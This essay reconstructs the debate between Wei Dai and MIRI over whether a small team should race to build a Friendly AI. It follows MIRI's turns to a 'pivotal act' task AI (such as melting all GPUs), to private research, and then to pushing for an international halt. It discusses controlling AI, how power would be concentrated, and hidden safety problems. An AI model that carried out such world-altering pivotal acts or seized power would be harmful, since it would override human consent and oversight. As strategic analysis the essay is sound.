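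Dai feared that Yudkowsky would take on the philosophical problems and "solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly". If the only danger, apart from bringing general AI closer, had been that he would fail and waste his donors' money, Dai would have wanted him to try. Yudkowsky had often said that he had solved metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Dai was totally dissatisfied with the solution and wrote several posts explaining why. Dai also thought him overconfident about utilitarianism and personal identity. Dai may have been wrong about any of these, but a team cannot claim very high standards of proof for an answer that a well-informed and sympathetic reader rejects.

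### Who would catch the mistakes

Muehlhauser's 2012 recruiting plan, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, called for "superhero mathematicians" with the ability of medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who would also be trustworthy, altruistic, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing AI risk. Dai observed that the team seemed to consist of one philosopher like Yudkowsky and a group of mathematicians, and asked how the mathematicians would catch the philosopher's mistakes. He thought that if the institute did not expect to find a second such philosopher, that was reason enough not to build the team.

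Dai also questioned whether altruism and deep commitment belonged on the list of virtues to select for, since a highly rational person would be quite uncertain about morality and ready to change their mind about AI risk. Dai counted Yudkowsky's apparent certainty about utilitarianism as evidence against his rationality, and would rather have recruited people who strongly suspect that every idea has a flaw. Muehlhauser thanked Dai and promised to address these points in a follow-up.

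Earlier in 2012, in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, Dai had considered the reply that it was too early to give up and that someone should first investigate whether Friendly AI was feasible. Dai saw the sense in this but worried that the investigators might overrate their abilities, refuse to abandon years of work, or grow attached to their status as Friendly AI researchers. If most of them decided to give up, a dissenter could leave and take the dangerous knowledge to a new project.

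Commenters suggested hiring people solely to find faults, as one team writing software for NASA had done. Dai preferred the way cryptographers choose standards, in which dozens of teams submit designs and attack each other's, but doubted that a Friendly AI project would have the resources to do this. Another commenter proposed a method publishers use to estimate how many errors two proofreaders have missed. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the second reader caught half of what the first one caught, so 15 is probably about half of the total. That suggests 30 errors, 5 of which neither reader found. The method works only if the readers miss errors independently, and another commenter cited research showing that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. People who learned their philosophy from the same series of essays would probably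 share even more blind spots, so they would find few errors and be falsely reassured.

### A medium probability of success

In the August 2013 LessWrong thread *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a user asked what Yudkowsky had based his past claims to that effect on. Yudkowsky replied that he was taking at face value that nobody else seemed to be doing similar work. He argued that if this were an ordinary mathematics problem, people would expect paid researchers to make progress on it. He thought that those who expected otherwise were assuming that important tasks must be difficult, and "the universe contains no such rule."

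The user who had pressed him answered that progress is different from success, because MIRI would get only one attempt and was racing people with an easier problem, so getting 80 percent of the way might be worth nothing. Dai's argument also gives a reason to expect difficulty regardless of importance, which is that nobody can check the answers. Yudkowsky had told Karnofsky in 2012 that the problem had deep and subtle traps but not an endless number of them, and that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years and no penalty for guessing wrong. Dai could have agreed with that, but MIRI expected neither condition to hold.

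A research fellow at MIRI also thought "medium probability" was a big overestimate, but for a different reason. The fellow argued that if ten to fifty people could solve the problem in under fifty years, a few hundred AIs of roughly human ability, running 1,200 times faster, should solve it in less than a month. Dai replied that an AI might be very powerful and still unable to do philosophy. Dai also disliked the fellow's term "AI control" because it suggests an engineering problem like flight control, which people can solve step by step with enough money and staff.

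The fellow nevertheless thought MIRI well worth funding, since a 10 percent chance of averting a global catastrophe would be worth trillions of dollars, and governments had spent over $100 million tracking asteroids that posed a far smaller risk. The outside view can use a poor record in philosophy to show that success is unlikely, but an attempt that will probably fail can still be worth funding unless it also does harm. Dai therefore also needed the argument about side effects.

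### Whether the philosophy has to come first

The outside view applied especially strongly to Yudkowsky because he did not expect the AI to do the philosophy for him. In his reply to Karnofsky, he called an AI that could do philosophy a "Holy Grail", and said it was not at all clear how to write a program that would knowably give the right answer to a philosophical puzzle unless the programmer already had that answer. Paul Christiano disagreed that a good outcome requires such answers in advance. He thought people could build machines that pursue what we would have wanted if we had thought longer, or that leave their owners in control and able to make further choices. He saw whether a machine does either of these as mostly an empirical question, though hard to test. He asked Dai for one philosophical problem that people must solve before human-level AI arrives.

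Dai could not name one, because the problems depend on the design, but he expected every design to have its own. Someone would have to define "thought longer", or what it means to remain in control when the AI itself influences what people choose. Christiano answered that people can achieve many things without formally defining them, and that there are usually many ways to reach a goal, so it would be surprising if the same obstacle blocked them all. With the invented numbers above, a design that settles three questions at the start and leaves seven for later has a 73 percent chance of avoiding error at the start, compared with 35 percent for a design that settles all ten.

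Dai then explained that the post was aimed mostly at Yudkowsky and therefore assumed that an intelligence explosion would be relatively easy. If it was not, Dai worried that people who have short time horizons, or who think their values are simple and easy to pass on to a machine, would deploy each new kind of AI at once, while careful people stopped to work out how to control it. Because AIs are easy to copy, even a short delay could put careful people at a disadvantage, and their share of the future would shrink. Dai called the result value drift, meaning a change in the values of humanity as a whole, and thought that only a singleton, a single authority over the whole world, could prevent it.

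Christiano agreed that a singleton could reduce the danger by slowing progress, as it could for any dangerous technology, but he called this "a very far cry" from showing that nothing else would work. He would tentatively favour a project that sped up serious safety work twice as much as it sped up AI, and thought a tenfold ratio would be a clear win. He thought Dai's confidence rested only on intuition and a few unrepresentative examples. Dai's worry about competition may be a good one, but it no longer depends on the record of philosophy, so it does not answer Christiano's objection to the original argument.

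### Critics who got few answers

Before Yudkowsky joined the thread, Dai had wondered why people at MIRI so often failed to respond to criticism of their strategy. Muehlhauser said that replies take an enormous amount of time, and gave the example of Nick Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, which would take about two and a half years to write and cover what insiders might consider a tenth of the basics. Dai called this a generic excuse, reasonable for dismissing people who knew little about the subject, but not a critic who shared most of MIRI's assumptions and raised only one or two points at a time. Muehlhauser then wrote initial replies to two more of Dai's posts and offered to continue other discussions.

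Muehlhauser had already admitted to a similar problem in 2012. When he reviewed a draft of Karnofsky's long critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he said its complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered in clear writing. In September 2013, he told Dai that strategy meetings at MIRI quickly reached arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for five years or more and that, as far as he knew, nobody had written down. He had tried many ways of getting them written, including paying people to interview the two men. Dai thought the situation was crazy. The lack of written arguments also made overconfidence harder to detect, because outsiders could not check the reasoning for flaws.

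Kaj Sotala, who had done research for MIRI, gave another reason for his own silence. He agreed that Dai had found a real problem but did not think discussing it would help yet. He thought MIRI would have to try several strategies and see which looked promising. In 2013 MIRI was working on mathematics and trying to interest academics in it, which Sotala said could lead to either a small team or a large public research effort. Dai had understood that work as preparation for the small team, and he thought a large public effort was almost certainly unsafe because careless people would use its results first. He would have been happy to see MIRI try two other options Sotala mentioned, training safety experts for many AI projects and pushing for regulation. Dai said that keeping options open would have been a good argument if MIRI's current work had no immediate downsides.

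Dai also distrusted the critics. *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* (2012) lists what they wanted people to do instead, from computer security and better laws to brain emulation and ordinary AI research. These proposals could not all be right, and Dai suspected that most of them came from some failure of reasoning. A commenter replied that critics can be right about a bad plan without agreeing on a good one. For example, three critics might each narrow 10,000 possible research topics down to ten that include the best one, then pick a favourite from the ten at random. Almost any bad topic would be missing from all three lists, yet the critics would all choose the best topic only one time in a thousand.

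Dai accepted that disagreement among critics did not vindicate MIRI, but noted that the critics disagreed even about which projects would do harm, so funding several of their preferred projects was not safe. Dai also admitted to a habit of starting out too optimistic about a technology and losing hope after studying it in detail, as had happened with cryptographic tools meant to protect people from governments. That habit would lead Dai to prefer intelligence amplification to Friendly AI simply because Dai knew less about amplification.

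## What MIRI did next, and the debate reopened in 2025

MIRI never built a Friendly AI. By 2024 its main aim was an international agreement that would stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. Dai had already given some of the reasons for this reversal, but others came from the failure of MIRI's research and the sudden success of AI built elsewhere.

### Mathematics first

MIRI (2013) announced in April that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It separated the mathematical problems, which researchers could start on at once, from philosophical problems that nobody could yet state precisely, such as how to extrapolate human values. One of the mathematical problems was the Löbian obstacle. The logician Martin Löb proved that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true. An AI that acts only on proofs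 therefore has trouble trusting a successor that reasons in the same system.

MIRI put mathematics ahead of philosophy because good philosophical research was hard to buy and mathematics attracted academics more easily. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, for example, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. Neither reason concerned which problems were most likely to ruin a Friendly AI, and Dai thought those were the philosophical ones. MIRI also saw an advantage in the fact that mathematicians might work on a problem without thinking it important to society. Dai considered this a danger, because such people might not stop if the work began to help general AI. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI reported more confidence in its course and left most outreach to university groups.

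Dai later asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how MIRI could tell that its work was not irrelevant or harmful. The reply on MIRI's behalf was that there were only two visible ways to win: an aligned AI strong enough to stop dangerous ones, or global coordination on a very large scale. The AI looked slightly more promising. According to the reply, almost every other future already ended in an unfriendly AI, so leaked research would mostly make people lose sooner. Ten years that ended in systems with solid foundations would be better than twenty years, nineteen of hacks and one of patches. This is a serious answer to Dai's argument about side effects, but it assumes that the world would waste the extra ten years, which Dai wanted to use to raise smarter people.

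### A smaller AI and a pivotal act

In the mid-2010s, MIRI turned from the sovereign AI to a task AI that would carry out a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops others from building dangerous AI. The exact date is uncertain, but an AI-generated history that a participant posted under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* dates Yudkowsky's web page on the idea to June 2015. Taylor recalled that people at MIRI discussed melting all the GPUs, the chips that run AI. Taylor suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, and was told that the act had to be much bigger.

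MIRI (2017) argued in a fundraising post that humanity needed a stable period in which to think about the long-run future without locking in a bad one, and that an AI with only the minimum abilities required could bring that about. As one participant in the 2025 thread remembered the plan, a team, probably of emulated people, would then solve the full problem of Friendliness. This was close to what Dai had wanted in 2011, since it left the hardest philosophy to better minds, but it still required unenhanced humans to build one very powerful AI first.

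Dai has said that metaethics matters somewhat less for this plan, although a task AI would still need sound decision theory. Dai mainly objects that there is no good task to give the AI. If it burned all the GPUs, people would start building new ones the next day. The AI could presumably burn those too, but it would then have to police the world indefinitely, which is much of what made the sovereign AI hard to get right.

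### Private research and its failure

According to the timeline on MIRI's website, the funding and progress of AI projects made its leaders more worried in 2017 that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. They began a new programme to find foundations for an AI that people could align. The programme avoided gradient descent, the method that trains modern neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to reduce errors. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private by default. It worried that clearer ideas about AI might help others build more capable systems, and it wanted its researchers to think without censoring themselves.

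Dai had warned about dual-use research since 2011, and Muehlhauser had agreed in principle, but MIRI only now organised most of its work around the danger. Secrecy also made another of Dai's worries more serious, because fewer outsiders could catch the team's mistakes.

Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. This was partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon they thought general AI might come. Soares did not know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

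Dai had predicted that unenhanced humans would make slow progress. But the work failed before most of his philosophical objections could apply. MIRI never finished a design, so it couldn't build mistaken metaethics into one.

In 2011 Shulman had predicted that a small team could stop and abandon a line of research, and Habryka thought MIRI had done so. Dai had feared that researchers would refuse to give up years of work, but MIRI's leaders gave up theirs in public. This was an easier test than the one Shulman described, because they dropped a project that was not working, while Shulman's team would have had to drop a design that seemed to work but that nobody could show was safe. Some of MIRI's older theoretical research carried on without it. A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter described a network of former staff who were looking for money to continue. MIRI had not judged that research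 harmful, but Dai had been right to ask how it would get everyone to stop if it ever did.

### Governments first

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, explained that MIRI had less hope of a technical solution in time. He said it had more hope in politics because the public and policymakers had taken warnings of extinction more seriously in 2023 than it expected. He still thought policy "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan looked worse to him. One colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer term.

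Dai says new evidence of technical difficulty was the main reason MIRI gave up its plan. This fits what Soares wrote in 2020, but Bourgon also gave a second reason, which was that governments had started to listen. MIRI had long known that a halt would be desirable but had thought it too hard to get. Dai had recommended delay since 2011, but does not seem to have predicted this change in governments.

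According to another footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They thought it should first enhance people, for example by uploading them, and let the smarter people work out alignment. This is very close to Dai's old position. One commenter asked whether it would then be better to work on uploading than on a halt. Another replied that enhancement was decades away and extremely dangerous AI only a few years away, so the halt had to come first.

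MIRI has since described itself as having two teams, one for communications and one for governance. The governance team's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt dangerous advances until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk. On its website in 2026, MIRI writes that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the only reasonable response is to stop all AI development until someone has solved alignment. MIRI has money to campaign with, having raised $3.4 million of a hoped-for $6 million in its 2025 fundraiser and then received two more large gifts, one of them $10 million (*Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026).

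### What the failure can show about 2013

MIRI's failure to solve Friendly AI by 2020 is only weak evidence for Dai's view of the difficulty over Muehlhauser's. Muehlhauser had estimated in 2013 that a solution would take 50 to 150 years without a race, so he too should have expected none by 2020. Suppose, with invented numbers, that MIRI had a 99 percent chance of failing by then if Dai was right about the difficulty and a 90 percent chance if Muehlhauser was. Someone who had given the two views even odds should now give Dai's about 52 percent. The failure is stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's belief in a medium probability of success, though a project with those odds can still fail.

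The later history also cannot show how Dai's alternative would have turned out, because nobody tried it on any scale, and even a child conceived in 2013 would still be at school. Nor can it show whether MIRI would have launched a flawed AI, because MIRI never had one to launch. That Soares and Yudkowsky came to agree with Dai about enhancement is better evidence, since they had argued for the other side and knew the research firsthand. But they changed their minds after a decade of evidence that nobody had in 2013, so it does not follow that they should have agreed with him then.

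### Five arguments that do not depend on difficulty

Dai tried to get around this problem in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. Dai expected anyone defending the plan today to say that nobody could know how hard alignment would be, so it was worth trying in case it was easy. Dai replied that the plan was bad even if alignment was easy, for five reasons:

1. MIRI was relying on its own novel or controversial metaethics.
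2. A small team was unlikely to find every illegible safety problem in time. An illegible problem is a danger that developers and decision-makers do not recognise or understand, and so will not wait to solve.
3. Success would have given a small group the power to alter or destroy the world.
4. Most people would not have trusted MIRI, or any similar group, with this if they had known about it. MIRI would therefore have had to break widely held ethical rules.
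5. As MIRI could have foreseen, the plan drew rivals such as DeepMind and OpenAI into the race, and people who wanted a pause struggled to get attention.

The point about illegible problems updates the dilemma Dai described in 2013, that a small team would either never run its AI or run it without good enough reason. Dai admitted that the term is new but thought it should have been obvious to MIRI that there could be hidden traps.

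The arguments about power and consent seem to have played little part in Dai's earlier posts. Of his arguments, these depend least on forecasts, and they would apply even to a team of flawless philosophers. Dai linked them to the Statement on Superintelligence, which opposes building superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe.

### The comparison with cryptography

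Dai explained the argument about metaethics in *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics*, also from late 2025, with a story from an internship in the cryptography department of a large software company. Someone in another department had invented a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output should look random to anyone without its secret key, and wanted to use it in a product instead of an established one. None of the department's three permanent cryptographers specialised in breaking such programs, so the job went to Dai, who had no experience of it either. Dai quickly found a clean attack, and the inventor gave up. Cryptographers have so many experiences like this that they learn to distrust their own confidence, and they tell others "don't roll your own crypto".

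Philosophers can rarely refute a theory so decisively, because anyone who meets an implausible consequence can simply accept it. They also have no standard library of theories to fall back on. One commenter thought the comparison therefore failed, since every well-studied metaethical theory has known problems. Dai answered that people in both fields are overconfident. Many philosophers, he said, are sure of positions that contradict one another, and many accept very strange conclusions when they could become less certain instead. Another commenter objected that the rule is good for software engineers but would stop researchers from inventing anything. Dai had already explained in a footnote to the post that he wanted people to go on inventing metaethical ideas, but not to build anything important on one before extensive review and consensus.

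A mistake of this kind could ruin an AI that otherwise works as intended. Designers who believe in objective moral truths might build an AI to find and follow them, which would be disastrous if there are none. If designers assume that people cannot be wrong about their own values, their AI would do nothing to help people avoid moral errors. Dai suggested that researchers first look for designs with acceptable results under every plausible theory and, if that proved impossible, tell company leaders and governments so and support a pause. This seems more practical than waiting for consensus, because philosophers' answers changed little between the 2009 and 2020 surveys.

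### Whether enough scrutiny could justify a launch

One commenter would have wanted MIRI to go ahead if it had a real solution, had checked everything three or four times, and had found a sane and moral way to settle who would govern the result. Dai again answered with an example from cryptography. Some widely used algorithms and protocols had published security proofs that anyone could check for flaws, yet turned out years later to be insecure because the proofs rested on false assumptions. For example, a proof might assume that an attacker sees only encrypted messages, when a real attacker can also measure how long a computer takes to produce them. A small team working quickly and in secret on a harder problem would be even less likely to notice such a gap.

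The commenter thought this argument proved too much. Experts can build systems that are probably secure against certain attacks, given certain mathematical conjectures, and amateurs' overconfidence does not show that experts can't tell when they have done so. The commenter had signed the Statement on Superintelligence and thought nobody should build general AI, but that if someone was going to build it anyway, it might be right to build a safe one first. Dai would not endorse even that, because people tend to think that they are careful and others are reckless.

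Dai would have worried less if the scrutiny had come from thousands of world-class researchers over years or decades, as it does when cryptographers choose a public standard. Dai is right that MIRI's plan had no room for this, since it needed speed and secrecy. That was a good reason not to trust MIRI's procedure in 2013, but it does not show that no project could deserve trust.

Dai went further and said it was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas were far from working, because if they had almost worked, MIRI would have had "a high chance of destroying the world". This assumes that Yudkowsky would have launched a design he was wrong about. Dai's evidence was that Yudkowsky had been willing to be the team's only philosopher. The commenter thought the same exchange showed that Yudkowsky was overconfident about finding answers, but saw no sign that he would have mistaken a wrong answer for a right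 one.

### Whether any other project would have done better

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote what was apparently the longest defence of MIRI in the thread, which he described as about a quarter devil's advocacy. He agreed that untested philosophy, hidden dangers, concentrated power and a lack of consent were all really bad, but saw basically no hope of avoiding them. He argued that an international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN might follow a fairer procedure, but it would still use its own metaethics at best, overlook illegible problems and put key staff in a position to seize power. If it waited for the whole world to agree, someone else would build the AI first. A commenter added that the case for MIRI's plan had always been that every other plan was worse, so Dai could not refute it by listing its faults.

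Dai does need a better alternative, but any company in today's race can use the same defense. If each company goes ahead because it expects the others to be worse, they create the race they use to justify going ahead.

Byrnes also doubted that MIRI's plan had inspired its rivals, which is the weakest of Dai's five arguments. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first heard about general AI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and Yudkowsky later provided an introduction to the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky could have done both without any plan to build an AI. Byrnes guessed that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had expected MIRI to fail, not feared that it would win. Publicity about superintelligence may have sped up AI, but in 2004 Dai had himself recommended publicising the dangers. Another commenter asked for examples of the plan drawing anyone into the race, and nobody in the thread answered.

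Dai also suspected that Yudkowsky's optimism about building Friendly AI had drawn attention away from enhancing humans, but he had no direct evidence. One commenter offered another explanation, saying that in several conversations about funding such work, people had assumed MIRI was already doing it.

### Whether smarter people would help

Byrnes then turned to Dai's alternative, arguing that most existing geniuses do not work on Friendly AI and that geniuses have probably done more to advance unfriendly AI. More of them would speed up both, so the same disaster would arrive sooner. People far above today's level of intelligence might see the danger and stop, but Byrnes thought intelligence and good judgment about AI were somewhat independent. A few thousand geniuses would not end up in charge either, since millions of people are already cleverer than many of the people in charge now. Parents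 might one day select embryos for personality as well, but Byrnes saw no reason to expect them to favour children who would reduce the risk over those who would add to it.

This is a strong objection to Dai's hope in 2011 that very intelligent builders would recognise when they could not make an AI safe. It is weaker if governments halt AI development first, because enhanced researchers could not then simply join the race. Without a halt, enhancement might well do harm. Dai's original proposal included an attempt to delay AI, and Soares and Yudkowsky now want both a halt and enhancement.

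### What to do with the time

Dai also asked why so few people had argued against MIRI's plan if it was so bad. As a student, Dai had expected whole academic disciplines to study which route humanity should take to superintelligence. Dai now thinks that humans may be as bad at strategy as they are at philosophy, and that AI may be bad at both. Dai still concludes, as twelve years earlier, that people should try to pause or slow AI to buy time. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, Dai returned to several of these themes, including illegible problems and whether a good future requires agreement among philosophers or only well-designed institutions.

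Vanessa Kosoy, whose mathematical work MIRI had counted among its most interesting public research of 2020, also supports a ban on unfriendly AI but strongly disagreed that the race to build a Friendly AI was a mistake. Replying to another of Dai's posts, Kosoy argued that even something close to the best possible governance would only buy time, and that the final solution has to come from technical research. Kosoy thought people should invest in both, because extra effort in either brings diminishing returns. By a race, Kosoy meant working with others to reach a real solution as fast as possible, not trying to reach it before them.

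Kosoy also drew a different lesson from the record of philosophy, arguing that philosophers had lacked the right tools and that theoretical computer science now provides them. In Kosoy's view, a description of what humans want is bound to be complicated, but there may be a fairly simple theory of what it means for anything to have preferences, just as the laws by which continents form are simpler than the shape of Africa. One commenter replied that any formal version of an ethical problem would leave out whatever made people care about it. Kosoy answered that useful ideas always start out half-baked, and that people who demand unassailable foundations from the start will never make progress.

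Another commenter objected that the need for a Friendly AI does not make building one the first priority, and recalled that the early MIRI had kept its research closed and trusted nobody else to build a superintelligence. Kosoy's race differs from MIRI's plan on both points, and most of Dai's five arguments do not apply to it, because researchers can develop a theory without planning to launch anything. They can also publish it for thousands of others to check, as Dai would want. But publishing the theory would also give it to people building unfriendly AI, so the faster Kosoy's programme succeeds, the more it depends on the ban holding.
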